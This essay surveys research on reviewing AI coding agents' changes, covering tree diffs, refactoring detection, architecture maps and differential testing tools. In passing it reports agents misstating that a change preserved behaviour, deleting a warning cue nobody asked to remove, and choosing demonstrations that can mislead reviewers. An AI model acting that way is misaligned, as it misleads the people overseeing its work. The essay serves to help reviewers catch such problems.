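Spinellis's second argument seems stronger. Programmers who work without AI on unfamiliar code have to understand it, or their changes won't work. Someone who approves an AI-written change that has passed its tests faces no such check, and may wrongly believe they have understood it. The essay offers no new data, but cites research in which people overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices. Oertel and colleagues provide some evidence on both sides. Participants who rated their understanding higher found the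 planted changes faster, so the ratings were somewhat informative. But 18 of 33 gave the same rating to the code they had written and the code they had produced with the LLM, even though the group as a whole did worse on the LLM code.

### Does it matter if people read less?

One could argue that review was never very good at finding bugs, so little is lost if people stop reading closely. Warne (2021), an experienced programmer, reports in *On Code Reviews* finding outright bugs perhaps once or twice a year when reviewing, and wonders whether the reason is poor reviewing or competent colleagues. If 14% of review comments are about defects, and most of those defects are small, the time might be better spent on tests.

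I think this objection is partly right. The experiments show that people reading a diff often miss a changed comparison, and better tests would be a good use of the time. But review can be valuable even if it catches few bugs per person, since one or two a year for each reviewer adds up to a lot in a large company. McIntosh (2014) studied three large open-source projects (Qt, VTK and ITK) and estimated that components where few changes were reviewed had up to two additional defects after release, and components where reviewers took little part had up to five. These are associations, and neglected components may have had other problems. Rahman and colleagues found that files with more review comments were no less likely to need a fix soon afterwards, but reviewers presumably comment most on files that look troublesome, so this is weak evidence that the comments achieved nothing.

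The objection also leaves out other purposes of review that more tests wouldn't serve, such as improving the code, finding better solutions and spreading knowledge of the system. Mäntylä and Lassenius point out that running a program can't reveal that its code is hard to maintain, and suggest that review is most valuable for software with a long life.

According to Bacchelli and Bird's survey, proposing an alternative solution takes nearly as much understanding of the change as finding a defect, but the other purposes of review take noticeably less. A reviewer can ask for a better name without knowing exactly what the function does, and automated tools can increasingly make such comments too. So the objection holds for style improvements but not for spreading knowledge, where understanding is what the review is supposed to produce. One senior developer told Bacchelli and Bird that a review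 was not as good as it could have been if the reviewer learned nothing about that area of the code.

The old record may also be a poor guide to agents' changes because it comes from code that people wrote themselves. Warne's colleagues and the developers at Microsoft in 2012 had to understand their code well enough to make it work. Reviewers found few bugs partly because someone had already thought about the code. The reviewer of an agent's change may be the first person to think about it, so there is no reason to expect as few bugs.

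## Structural diffs and architecture maps

A line diff marks moved code the same way it marks changed code, and many reviewers miss a changed comparison even in a short diff. A structural diff compares the two versions as parsed program trees or architecture maps instead of lines of text. This is meant to help reviewers spend little attention on moved code and notice the real edits.

### How a tree diff works

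To run or analyze a program, a computer first parses its text into a tree. Each node has a type, such as "if" or "compare", and may have a value, such as the operator `>=`. The old `checkout` function from the discount example looks like this, slightly simplified:

```
function checkout
    parameter prices
    assign
        s
        call sum
            prices
    if
        compare >=
            s
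            100
        assign
            s
            multiply
                s
                0.9
    return
        s
```

GumTree, a tool from 2014, is the usual model for comparing two such trees. *Fine-grained and Accurate Source Code Differencing*, by Falleri, Morandat and colleagues, describes how it first pairs up nodes from the old and new trees, then uses the pairs to list the edits. Finding the shortest possible list is impractical for large trees once moves are allowed, so GumTree uses rules of thumb. Falleri and colleagues say developers don't care about the shortest list and want one that reflects what the change's author did.

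The first pass pairs identical subtrees from the top down, starting with the tallest. It skips single names and numbers, because a name like `s` appears in many places. In the discount example it finds three pairs: `s = sum(prices)`, `s * 0.9` and `return s`. The two comparisons have different operators, so they stay unpaired for now.

The second pass works from the bottom up and pairs containers, such as `if` statements and functions. Two containers of the same type can match if enough of what is inside them already matches. GumTree measures this with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

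dice(a, b) = 2 × (number of descendants of a paired with descendants of b) / (descendants of a + descendants of b)

The old `if` has eight descendants and the new one has seven. Three from each are already paired (the multiplication and its two operands), so the coefficient is 2 × 3 / 15 = 0.4. Falleri and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 in their worked example, so the two `if` statements match. GumTree then searches inside them for unpaired nodes and pairs the two comparisons, which have the same type but different operators.

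The pairs determine the edits. An old node without a partner is a delete, and a new node without one is an insert. A pair with different values is an update, and a pair whose parents aren't paired with each other is a move. The mistake in the discount code appears as a single update, from `>=` to `>`.

A reviewer would want the rest of the list to describe a new function, `apply_discount`, with the `if` statement moved into it, plus a few small edits to connect the two functions. GumTree instead matches the old `checkout` to `apply_discount`, because it picks the function with the higher coefficient and ignores names. Nine of the old function's 16 descendants now have partners among the 11 in `apply_discount`, for a coefficient of 0.67. Only four have partners among the eight in the new `checkout`, for a coefficient of 0.33. GumTree would therefore report that someone renamed `checkout` to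 `apply_discount` and then wrote a new function called `checkout`.

The result also depends on the threshold. Falleri and colleagues used 0.5 in their large-scale evaluation. At that setting the published rules would leave the two `if` statements unpaired, and the changed operator would disappear into a block of deleted code and a block of inserted code. (These are hand calculations on the simplified tree, and a particular release of the tool may behave differently.)

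Falleri and colleagues also tested whether people find GumTree's output easier to understand than a line diff. Three of them compared the two on 144 pairs of files. At least two of the three preferred GumTree for 66 pairs, preferred the line diff for 12, and saw no difference for 61. However, the raters had built GumTree themselves. Each pair also contained only one small code change, so the test provides little evidence about large changes.

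GumTree is fast enough to be practical, taking 20 milliseconds on average for the Java files in one project. But it needs a parser for every programming language, while a line diff works on any text. *BDiff* (2025), a paper on improving line diffs, notes that recent research has mostly focused on tree-based diffs, and that scholars often use the results for further research.

### Recognizing refactorings

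According to Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024), moving a large part of a function into a new one usually produces a false rename like the one in the discount example. They blame the design of tools like GumTree, which treat every language alike and so can't use what a programmer would know about names and calls.

One structural diff tool extends RefactoringMiner, a program that detects 60 kinds of refactoring. When a change replaces part of a function with a call to a new function, the tool looks for the missing code inside the new function. It can also track code that moves to other files and match one new passage with several old ones, as when a programmer replaces two copies of the same code with one shared function. GumTree, another structural diff tool, can match each syntax-tree node with only one other. In a real example where two copies were merged, it matched one copy correctly but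 matched the other with unrelated new code.

To measure accuracy, Alikhanifard and Tsantalis built a benchmark of correct pairings for 800 bug-fixing commits and 188 refactoring commits. Precision is the share of a tool's pairings that are correct, and recall is the share of correct pairings that the tool finds.

| Precision / recall | Bug fixes, whole statements | Refactorings, whole statements | Refactorings, including parts of statements |
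|---|---|---|---|
| RefactoringMiner 3.0 | 99.8% / 99.6% | 99.7% / 99.5% | 99.6% / 99.2% |
| GumTree 3.0 (greedy version) | 99.2% / 98.4% | 91.5% / 74.1% | 84.1% / 70.2% |

The last column matters most for a changed operator, because an operator is only part of a statement. GumTree does well on small fixes, where a line diff would also be readable, and much worse on refactorings, where reviewers need the most help. RefactoringMiner's near-perfect scores are probably slightly inflated, because the same research group built the tool and the benchmark, and took the refactoring commits from a collection it had already used to test RefactoringMiner. The gap between the tools is still too large to dismiss, and their different methods explain it well.

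Pairing old and new code accurately doesn't guarantee a better review. *RAID* (Brito and Valente, 2021) came closer to testing whether it helps by putting a refactoring-aware display into daily use. RAID is a browser extension that adds an "R" button next to each refactoring it detects in a GitHub pull request. For a moved function, the button opens a window that shows the old and new code side by side and highlights only the lines that differ. Eight professional developers at a company that makes software for musical products used it for three months in 2020. They created 325 pull requests, 84 of which contained refactorings.

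RAID cut the median number of marked lines from 14.5 to 2 for a moved function, and from 113 to 55 for a function extracted from another. Reviewers clicked 29% of the buttons for moved functions but only 13% of those for changes to a function's signature, which an ordinary diff already shows clearly. All eight developers said the tool improved on GitHub's diff.

Brito and Valente conclude that RAID reduces mental effort, but they infer this from line counts and the distance that code moved. The trial had no comparison group, and nobody counted missed faults. Ten of the moves and extractions that the detector reported (13.2%) were false. A false report seems worse than a missing one, because a reviewer who believes that code only moved has a reason to skip it.

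The word "refactoring" can mislead in the same way. These detectors match the shape of an edit and tolerate small changes to the code. "Extract Function" would be an accurate label for what the agent did to the discount code, even though some customers now pay more. RAID's window is useful here because it shows the remaining differences. Some earlier tools hid refactorings entirely, which would be dangerous if the detector had accepted an edit with a changed operator as a refactoring.

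*Understanding Code Change with Micro-Changes* (Chen, Lanza and Hayashi, 2024) gives small edits plain-language names. Its catalog has 20 kinds of change to conditions, and one of them, "Adjust Condition Boundary", describes the mistake in the discount example. In one real commit, a diff of nearly 40 lines consisted of an inverted condition and some code that moved as a result. Across 73 open-source Java projects, the paper's detector accounted for 67.1% of the changes to conditions.

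A reviewer who saw "Adjust Condition Boundary" on a supposed refactoring would know where to look. But the detector compares each function only with its earlier version and skips new functions. In the discount example, it could detect that `checkout` lost a condition, but it would not compare `>=` with `>`, because the `>` is in a new function. Combining this catalog with a tool that tracks code moved into new functions looks like an obvious next step.

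### Splitting a mixed change

Many changes serve several purposes at once, and a clean diff doesn't show the reviewer which edit serves which purpose. Researchers call such changes tangled. *Atomizer* (2026) reports estimates that they account for 11% to 40% of commits in real projects, and gives an example with 131 edited regions in 24 files. Agents may make this worse. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that agents' patches for a standard set of programming tasks are twice as large as those people wrote.

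Separating a refactoring from a new feature lets the reviewer know which changes are meant to affect the program's behavior. Any behavioral difference in the refactoring then needs an explanation. When the two are mixed, the reviewer has to work out for each line whether it was meant to change behavior.

*CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) groups edits by which functions call which. It starts with a changed function that no other function in the pull request calls, then lists the changed functions it calls, whichever files they are in. For the discount change, `apply_discount` would appear right below `checkout`, so the old and new comparisons would be close together even if a real project kept them in separate files. One of the researchers inspected 15 pull requests by hand and found that 58 of the 110 called functions a reviewer needed to read were in a different file from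 the caller.

Seven developers tried the display and compared it with GitHub's. The display helped them orient themselves and move through the code with less scrolling and searching, but some functions appeared in several groups, which could be confusing. Calls also link only some of the functions edited in a typical change. Among 7,490 pull requests that edited at least one function, the median share of edited functions with a call link to another edited function was 30%.

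*Atomizer* points out that code dependencies are an imperfect guide to purpose, because linked edits can serve unrelated purposes and edits made for the same reason may have no link. Newer methods therefore use a language model to group edits by purpose. Jiang and colleagues add a check, missing from earlier methods, that the program still runs after each step.

The RucTangle paper gives the example of a file that contains a list of available backends and the name of the default one. An agent replaces `local` with `sqlite` in both places. If a tool puts these two edits into separate commits, in either order, the default refers to a missing entry after the first commit and the file won't load. RucTangle has a model propose an ordered series of commits, then checks that the project's tests can be loaded after each one. If the check fails, it tries a different order, then asks the model to regroup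 the edits, and as a last resort merges neighboring commits.

On 131 agent-written patches, every series from RucTangle passed the check, while between 20.6% and 37.4% of those from four other methods contained at least one version that didn't load. The split histories also helped two other coding agents repair faulty patches, raising one agent's success rate from 26.9% to 31.3% and the other's from 30.8% to 36.0%. Some of that gain probably comes from RucTangle also showing the agents which commit had probably caused the fault, which it identified by running the failing tests on the intermediate versions. The label on a group of edits can be wrong, and in one attempt an agent kept doubting a correct repair because it conflicted with a misleading commit message.

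None of this shows that people review better when someone splits a change for them. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment in which di Biase and colleagues had 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students review two changes to a small Java version of Pac-Man. One change added behavior for an enemy, and the other moved a method shared by all the enemies into a common parent class. Half of the participants got both changes in one pull request, and the other half got a separate pull request for each. The code contained three planted faults.

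| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found (out of 42 possible) | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. Both groups understood the purpose of the changes equally well. In screen recordings, people with separate pull requests opened related files for context more often, which di Biase and colleagues think explains their greater accuracy.

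An earlier study by Tao and Kim was more encouraging. Participants answered questions about a change more accurately when they saw it divided into groups, and took about the same time. But di Biase and colleagues describe that evaluation as preliminary, and answering questions about a change is a different task from finding faults in it.

The experiment had 28 participants, too few to show that splitting never helps. The whole change was about 100 mixed lines, which a person can sort out without much help. Splitting might well help more with an 800-line pull request from an agent, but the experiment provides no evidence for that. For now, convenience and easier debugging later are stronger reasons to split a change than catching more faults.

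*AI can write more code than teams can review* (Gill, 2026) presents a CodeRabbit interface that turned a 45-file pull request into six reading paths, one of which connects the ten files involved in signing a user in. Gill sensibly describes the grouping as a proposal that reviewers should be able to challenge, and every path leads back to the exact lines. But the article is by a vendor and gives no measurements. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a related system that compares a change with what the developer wanted and ranks parts of the code by how much they deserve review. The paper evaluates the ranking component against an existing AI reviewer on 298 diffs, but this doesn't show whether people who follow the ranking make better decisions.

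### Architecture maps after each agent edit

Someone working with a coding agent may want to know whether it stayed within the part of the system it was supposed to touch, as well as which lines it changed. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), built at Columbia University, addresses this with a map that shows the program as boxes joined by arrows. The boxes are parts of the system or outside services, and the arrows show how data and requests pass between them. After each agent edit, Rasoi compares the new map with the previous one, colors whatever was added, modified or removed, and shows a count of each. The user can start with the whole system and zoom in to individual components.

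Twelve people who regularly use coding agents installed Rasoi and used it for a week on their own projects, which included an Android accessibility service, a plasma physics simulation and a mortgage platform. Sahni and colleagues checked in with them every day, interviewed them at the end and gave them a survey.

In the most striking case, the developer of the accessibility service had asked an agent to make the system more robust. Afterwards the map's legend showed "-1", meaning that one element had been removed, which the developer hadn't asked for. The agent had deleted a short audio cue that warned users. A line diff would also have shown the deletion, but probably among many other edits.

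Another participant had asked an agent to break a portfolio website into separate modules. The map showed no new or deleted boxes, even at the most detailed level, which made the participant suspicious before running anything. The code turned out to be broken. A third participant, extending a pipeline for evaluating machine-learning models, discovered that the agent had not updated the loading and evaluation scripts. Both participants noticed that an expected change was missing, which is hard to notice in a line diff because it shows only what changed.

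In the survey, 10 of the 12 agreed that Rasoi made them more confident in their understanding of the system, while only two agreed that it made them trust the agent more. Sahni and colleagues consider this a good outcome, and it is better than the reverse, because a tool for checking an agent's work should sometimes lower trust in the agent. Eleven said they better understood how a change fitted into the larger system, and eight found the tool most useful at particular moments, usually after a big edit, rather than throughout their work.

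The study measured confidence, however, not accuracy. It had no group working with ordinary diffs, agent summaries or a map without change markers, and Sahni and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't separate Rasoi's value from that of these alternatives. Daily questions about the tool may also have prompted people to inspect their code more carefully than usual. The deleted audio cue and the missing modules show that a map can expose such problems, but nobody knows how many other problems the maps failed to show.

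A more basic difficulty is that the maps are drawn by a language model, the participant's own coding agent. According to the paper's appendix, developers copy rules into the agent's environment that require it to describe the architecture in a structured file after each version. A separate program validates the file, displays it and works out the differences. The comparison is therefore mechanical, but it compares the model's descriptions of the code. The agent decides what counts as a component and which connections to include, and the design leaves out minor ones to keep the map readable.

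A Rasoi map is thus closer to an agent's written summary than to a line diff or GumTree's output. If the agent overlooks a component, or describes the same code differently the next day, the map can omit a real change or show one that never happened. In the website case, therefore, the agent may have created no modules, or it may have created some and left them off the map. Sahni and colleagues think the first is likely, but they don't report checking the maps against the code. One participant said the map helped clarify key details that a summary from Claude had missed, which suggests that drawing a map may lead a model to be more systematic, though the map still depends on the model.

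A program could extract at least some of the map directly from the code, as Gyawali and colleagues do with function calls. This map would probably be more cluttered and less helpful about purpose, but an agent couldn't leave a connection off it by mistake. Sahni and colleagues cite research from 1995 in which developers drew the structure they believed their system had, and a tool compared the drawing with the structure it recovered from the source. This comparison would suit an agent's work well, because the developer could state in advance which parts should change.

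### Small edits with large effects

Structural displays show how a program's code is organized differently, though they are sometimes presented as showing how its behavior changed. The number of edits they show can be a poor guide to the effect on behavior. Renaming `s` to `total` throughout `apply_discount` produces four updates in a tree diff and changes nothing for customers, while replacing `>=` with `>` produces one update and raises the price of some orders.

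Architecture maps are even less sensitive to such edits. A map of the shop's program would have the same boxes and arrows whichever operator the agent had used. The missing audio cue was easy to spot because the map had an element for it. If the agent had kept the cue but set its volume to zero, users would have lost the same warning, and the map might well have looked unchanged.

Structural diffs and architecture maps also handle changes to settings poorly. In the backend example, changing one word in the default without updating the list to match stops the file from loading, but a tree diff would record this as one updated piece of text. A display built around function calls has no obvious place for this edit, and participants in the CG-Diff study found changes outside functions harder to notice. Such changes are common. Of the 9,310 pull requests that Gyawali and colleagues collected,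 1,820 (about 20%) changed no Python functions.

Structural diffs are still useful because they can reduce a long list of marked lines to a few edits that a reviewer has time to think about. A good one would put the changed operator near the top of the discount pull request. The reviewer would still have to work out which orders the change affects and whether that is acceptable.

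## Running both versions to expose differences

Computers can do much of the work of finding which orders a changed operator affects. Semantic-change detection is any automatic method for deciding whether two versions behave differently, and on which inputs. Formal methods try to prove that the versions match on every possible input. Differential tests run both versions on selected inputs so that a tool or a person can compare the results.

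### Asking a solver for an input

Formal checkers turn code into formulas. Many use symbolic execution, which runs a function with a symbol such as `s` in place of a number and records the result along each possible path. For the discount rule, this gives:

old(s) = 0.9s if s ≥ 100, and s otherwise

new(s) = 0.9s if s > 100, and s otherwise

The checker then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to look for an s for which old(s) and new(s) differ. Each version has two paths, so there are four combinations of paths.

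| Old path | New path | Totals that follow both | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ≥ 100 | s > 100 | Above 100 | Both 0.9s |
| s ≥ 100 | s ≤ 100 | Exactly 100 | 90 and 100 |
| s < 100 | s > 100 | None | – |
| s < 100 | s ≤ 100 | Below 100 | Both s |

The solver returns s = 100, which anyone can confirm by running both versions. If the agent had kept `>=`, the solver would have found no such s, which would prove the two rules equivalent for every total.

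The full `checkout` function is harder to check because it accepts a list of any length. Checkers can simplify the problem by using code that the two versions share. Both versions call `sum` on the same prices, so the checker can treat the totals as equal without analyzing `sum`. Regression verification, which Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman developed in the late 2000s, applies a similar idea to functions that call themselves. It assumes that the inner calls return the same results and checks whether the outer calls must then do so too. Differential symbolic execution, from 2008, uses shared code to reduce how much it analyzes. SymDiff, a Microsoft Research tool, translates programs into a common language and compares them function by function.

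These shortcuts can cause false alarms. A checker that lets `sum` return any number will report s = 100 even for a shop that sells only gift cards at 30 each, where the sum can never be 100. To prevent this, someone has to specify which orders are possible. A checker that treats prices as exact numbers can also miss differences caused by rounding.

The larger obstacle to formal checking is the need to describe everything the code calls, including databases, network services and libraries. This makes a pricing rule a much better candidate for a proof than a typical web application. No checker can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way, so most recent tools for everyday pull requests run the code instead.

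### Choosing which inputs to run

Suppose a tool tests the discount change with random orders, and every whole-number total from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely. Each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the difference, so the chance that n tests all miss it is

(1 − 1/1,000)^n.

With 1,000 tests, the tool would find nothing about 37% of the time, and getting that below 5% would take about 3,000 tests. If the totals were in cents and ran from 1 to 100,000, 1,000 random tests would miss the difference 99% of the time. A single test at exactly 100 always finds it, and a tool can get that number by reading the diff.

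Real order totals aren't evenly spread either. Customers who know about the discount may add an item to reach the threshold, so totals of exactly 100 could be fairly common. Replaying the shop's past orders might find the difference much sooner than testing with random numbers.

Language models can read a diff and propose boundary cases, but their tests often fail to reach the changed code. Many changed functions are private, so other programs aren't supposed to call them directly. DiffTestGen, Hu and colleagues' tool, traces calls backward from a private function to the public functions that lead to it. It gives the model up to five of the shortest routes, along with documentation. After running the model's tests on both versions, it marks the changed lines that no test reached and prompts the model for more tests. It stops when the tests cover all the changed lines or when another round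 brings no improvement.

Hu and colleagues compared DiffTestGen with the test generator from Pradel's Testora on 439 pull requests to four Python libraries.

| | Tests generated | Pull requests with a difference found | Changed lines covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testora's generator | 14,129 | 251 | 77.1% |
| Same generator, asked for more tests | 66,948 | 277 | 80.7% |
| DiffTestGen | 15,055 | 350 | 92.7% |

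Running nearly five times as many untargeted tests exposed differences in only 26 more pull requests. Explaining to the model how to reach the changed code, with no extra tests, exposed differences in 79 more. One pull request added a single line to an image-processing function in keras, a machine-learning library. Every test for it from the two Testora setups crashed because the model didn't know where to import the function from.

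DiffTestGen took about 16 minutes and cost about four cents per pull request. But the pull requests were small, averaging 12 changed lines of source code, and the tool skips any that modify more than three source files. An 800-line change from an agent could be much harder for the tool to handle.

Tests can also run every line and still miss a difference. Orders of 50 and 200 together run every line of both discount versions without exposing the difference. The tool would find it only if the model also tried an order of 100.

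Refactorings cause a different problem, because a test that calls a function by its old name won't run after someone renames the function. SemaDiff, by Ayub and colleagues, deals with this in Java programs by having a model write a small class that calls the changed code through public functions found in both versions. A model then writes tests for that class, and the tool runs them on each version.

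An example from Ayub and colleagues shows why running both versions is worthwhile. A commit to an Apache project shortened a function that returned a list of words. The old function returned an independent copy, and the new one returned a fixed-size view of the program's own data. Both lists would print the same text, but code that tried to add a word to the new one would get an error.

On the 183 commits that the three labelers had classified, SemaDiff found 53 of the 95 that changed behavior and raised no false alarms on the other 88. Tests that went through the generated classes exposed about 98% of the changes the tool found, compared with about 15% for tests that went through the developers' own calling code. For half of the commits, no existing code in the project called the changed part.

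Ayub and colleagues also gave models the commits and asked whether behavior had changed, without running any code. ChatGPT was right 86% of the time, compared with 76% for SemaDiff. But across the three models they tried, 15% to 19% of the commits labeled as changing behavior had not changed it. When SemaDiff reports a change, the reviewer gets a test that anyone can rerun, whereas a model's answer still needs checking. A natural way to combine them is to use the model's answers to decide where to test more.

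### Finding the differences that nobody wanted

Most pull requests are supposed to change behavior, so a list of every difference would often be too long to help. DiffTestGen found a behavioral difference in 80% of pull requests. Testora reports only the differences that seem unintended, based on the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion.

Testora first has a model write up to 40 tests and runs them on both versions. When the outputs differ, it removes lines from the end of the test for as long as the difference remains, which leaves a shorter example for a person to read. It then puts five questions to a model:

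1. Is the difference noteworthy, or only a matter of wording or formatting?
2. Could it come from randomness?
3. Does the test use only public functions?
4. Are its inputs legal?
5. Does the difference match what the developer intended?

Testora warns about a difference only if all five answers point to a problem. On 164 differences that Pradel had labeled by hand, 25 of them unintended, using all five questions instead of only the last one raised the share of warnings that were right from 24% to 58%. It also lowered the share of unintended differences that the tool caught from 91% to 60%.

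Across several testing campaigns, Testora found 19 bugs that pull requests had introduced and 11 that they had fixed by accident. Pradel reported the 13 bugs that were still present, and developers confirmed 10 and fixed eight. The model cost less than a cent per pull request.

This approach would suit the discount example. The agent claimed that behavior didn't change, so a tool could show the claim was false by finding a different price at 100. But if the agent had written that it moved the discount "for orders over 100" into a helper function, the same price difference would appear to match the description. When one agent writes both the code and the description, a misunderstanding can easily end up in both. The person's original request would be a better standard, although people often leave details out of requests too.

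A description also tends to draw attention to what is new. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from yt-dlp, a video downloader. A pull request was meant to handle broken links to videos embedded in posts. Tests based on the description would try broken links and pass, but the change also made the program reject working links.

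Fu and colleagues built ORION, which prompts a model to list the behavior that should change and the behavior that should stay the same before it writes any tests. For yt-dlp, one item on the second list was that posts with working links should still download. A test of that item passed on the old version and failed on the new one. ORION writes up to 24 tests at first, then up to 40 more for items that no test covers.

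To compare tools, Fu and colleagues collected 154 pull requests, half of which had introduced a bug that developers later traced back to them.

| | Warnings that were right (precision) | Faulty pull requests caught (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| ORION with DeepSeek | 59% | 64% |
| Testora with DeepSeek | 53% | 23% |
| DeepSeek, asked directly | 74% | 18% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 71% | 42% |

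ORION caught the most faulty pull requests, but about four in ten of its warnings were wrong. Much of its advantage appears to come from the lists, since recall fell to 26% when the model wrote tests directly from the diff. Some of the correct warnings may have been luck. For 38 of the 49 faulty pull requests that ORION flagged, its evidence was at least partly related to the bug that developers had reported.

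Fu and colleagues then ran ORION on 1,459 recently merged pull requests from four projects, and it gave 28 warnings. Later changes had already removed the behavior behind nine of them. Of the other 19, nine looked like real bugs, and maintainers have confirmed eight. Twenty-eight warnings are few enough for people to check, but nobody knows how many bugs ORION missed. ORION takes about 15 minutes per pull request, so it is better suited to running in the background than to answering questions during a review.

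### Asking engineers whether a change is expected

Meta has tried this kind of testing with "catching tests", which pass on the old code and fail on the proposed change (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*). Ordinary tests join the project's test suite to guard against future mistakes, but a catching test can't join along with the change it fails on. Someone must either fix the code or discard the test.

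In their most productive method, a model first infers what the change is for and how it could go wrong. It then writes faulty versions of the old code, each with one of those mistakes, and tests that pass on the old code but fail on a faulty version. The system runs these tests on the real change. In the discount example, one likely mistake would be replacing `>=` with `>` while moving the rule. A test for that mistake would check that an order of 100 costs 90, and the agent's version would fail it.

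This method produced failing tests for 49 of 617 changes (7.9%). A simpler method, which treats the change itself as the faulty version, did so for 26 of 654 (4.0%). Across all the methods in the study, including some that generated tests without using the change, 231 of 22,126 tests passed on the old code and failed on the new.

Most of these failures were false alarms. Some tests depended on details of how the code worked internally, such as how many times one function called another. Others used a faulty mock (a stand-in for another part of the system) or failed because a server was down. Becker and colleagues examined 600 failures by hand and wrote rules to recognize the common patterns. One rule treats any specific change in behavior as suspicious if the code change was supposed to be a refactoring. They also had several models judge each failure, which reduced the work for human reviewers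 by about 70%.

For the most promising cases, Becker and colleagues contacted 41 engineers. They began by describing the change in behavior in plain language, rather than showing the test. For example, they said that an expression used to be true and was now false, and asked whether the engineer expected it. Eight engineers (19.5%) confirmed a problem. According to Meta's own analysis, four of the eight problems would have caused serious failures in production. Two of the others led to defensive fixes, and the engineers who wrote the last two changes abandoned them.

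Engineers reported that they could dismiss an expected change in only a few minutes, so the company could tolerate four false alarms for every real problem. A reordering inside a large data structure would take much longer to judge, and the system gives such reports lower priority.

The system tested only high-risk changes, and people chose which cases were worth sending, so the 19.5% is not the success rate of an ordinary failing test. The method also relies on an engineer who knows what the change should do, so the answer to "is this expected?" may be less reliable when an agent wrote the code.

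### A difference is not yet a fault

Even researchers with plenty of time often can't tell whether a behavioral difference is a mistake. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compared each of 877 AI-written patches with the fix that the project's developers had written. The patches came from three AI tools, and all had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. The study therefore compared two new versions of the code rather than an old one and a new one.

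Wang and colleagues' tool, PatchDiff, has a model write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). They examined 77 of these patches by hand.

| Judgment of the AI patch | Patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

One of the incorrect patches was for sympy, a mathematics library. The patch was meant to fix a bug that made sympy wrongly reject some ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. It stopped the error by skipping the check in that situation, so sympy also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. Half of the 22 incorrect patches passed all of the project's tests, so PatchDiff found faults that the developers' tests missed.

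In two of the four correct cases, the difference came from an unrelated change in the developers' fix. In the other two, the generated test used inputs that the program was never meant to handle.

Most of the sample was uncertain because the issue descriptions didn't specify the behavior in question. One issue concerned a crash when saving figures in matplotlib, a plotting library. Both patches stopped the crash, but when a saved figure was reloaded, the AI patch left the figure's link to its drawing surface empty, while the developers' patch kept the link available. Nobody had written down which behavior was right. A better coding agent might make fewer outright mistakes, but it couldn't remove this uncertainty without asking someone.

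In 21 of the 77 cases, the difference came from the AI patch doing something extra, and in only four from it leaving something out. It therefore makes sense for reviewers to look for unrequested behavior first, although many of the extra changes might be harmless.

*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies and technical reports on testing software patches. It recommends separating an observed difference from the judgment that it is wrong, and keeping uncertain cases in a separate category. This seems right for code review too. Reviewers will soon learn to ignore a display that marks every difference as an error, but one that hides differences a model considers intended may hide an important one. Showing both results plainly, and saying when it is unclear whether the difference is an error, gives the reviewer a question small enough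 to answer.

### Plans, screenshots and recorded demonstrations

All these tools work best on functions that take an input and return an output. Pradel, for example, leaves graphical interfaces to future work. Other displays show effects that a test of a single function would miss.

Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud servers and databases, can print a plan of what it would create, modify or destroy before it applies a change. A one-word edit to a database's settings can appear as a single changed line in a line diff, while the plan shows that Terraform would delete the database and create it again. But the plan doesn't show whether anyone has backed up the database. Some details also remain unknown until Terraform applies the change, and the plan can become outdated if someone alters the servers before then.

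For websites, a tool can open the same pages in both versions, take screenshots and highlight the parts that differ. A reviewer can then see that a button has moved off the screen, which would be hard to predict from an edited style sheet. Dates, animations and small font differences can cause false alarms. Screenshots also show only the pages and data that the tool loads. For example, a screenshot of the checkout page with an order of 50 looks the same before and after the discount change, and no screenshot would reveal a new log line containing home addresses.

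Some coding agents can also use the program themselves and attach a recording. Agents in Google's Antigravity, a programming environment released in November 2025, produce screenshots and browser recordings, among other items, for people to review. A recording lets a reviewer watch a feature work without installing anything, and it is better evidence than a written claim that the feature works.

The weakness of such a recording is that the agent may choose what to demonstrate. By contrast, a Terraform plan covers every resource in the configuration it checks, and a screenshot tool covers the pages the project lists. An agent that had moved the discount rule could record orders of 50 and 200, both with the right price. The recording would be genuine, but the reviewer would get the wrong impression. The agent may not intend to deceive, because if it hasn't noticed the boundary, it has no reason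 to try an order of 100. Wu and colleagues point out that a generated test may likewise be based on the same misreading of the issue that produced the faulty patch.

Even if the agent did order exactly 100 worth of goods, a recording of only the new version would show a price of 100, which looks normal. The viewer would need to see the old price of 90 beside it to notice the change.

Reviewers can reduce the problem by having someone else choose the cases. Wu and colleagues distinguish tests that influence a patch while it is being written from evidence collected after the patch is final. An agent that can see a test's result can keep editing until the test passes, and it could do the same with a demonstration. A fairer demonstration would use cases the agent hadn't seen while working, such as past orders or examples the requester had set aside. A different model could also suggest cases,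 though it might misread the request in the same way.

### What "no difference found" establishes

If a formal checker proves that two versions are equivalent, the result covers every input in its description of the program. A differential test that finds no difference shows only that the two versions matched on the inputs tried, in that environment, for the effects that the tool recorded. The studies above can be used to estimate how often a wider conclusion would have been wrong.

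| | Cases without a warning | Known to be misses |
|---|---|---|
| DiffTestGen, behavioral differences | 89 | At least 20 (22%) |
| SemaDiff, behavioral differences | 123 | 37 (30%) |
| ORION with DeepSeek, bugs | 71 | 28 (39%) |

These figures follow from the papers' published results. DiffTestGen's 20 misses are pull requests in which a Testora setup found a difference and DiffTestGen didn't. The true number could be higher, because no tool found a difference in the remaining 69 pull requests. Hu and colleagues think most of those changes had little or no effect on behavior, which is plausible, since many were refactorings or improvements to type information.

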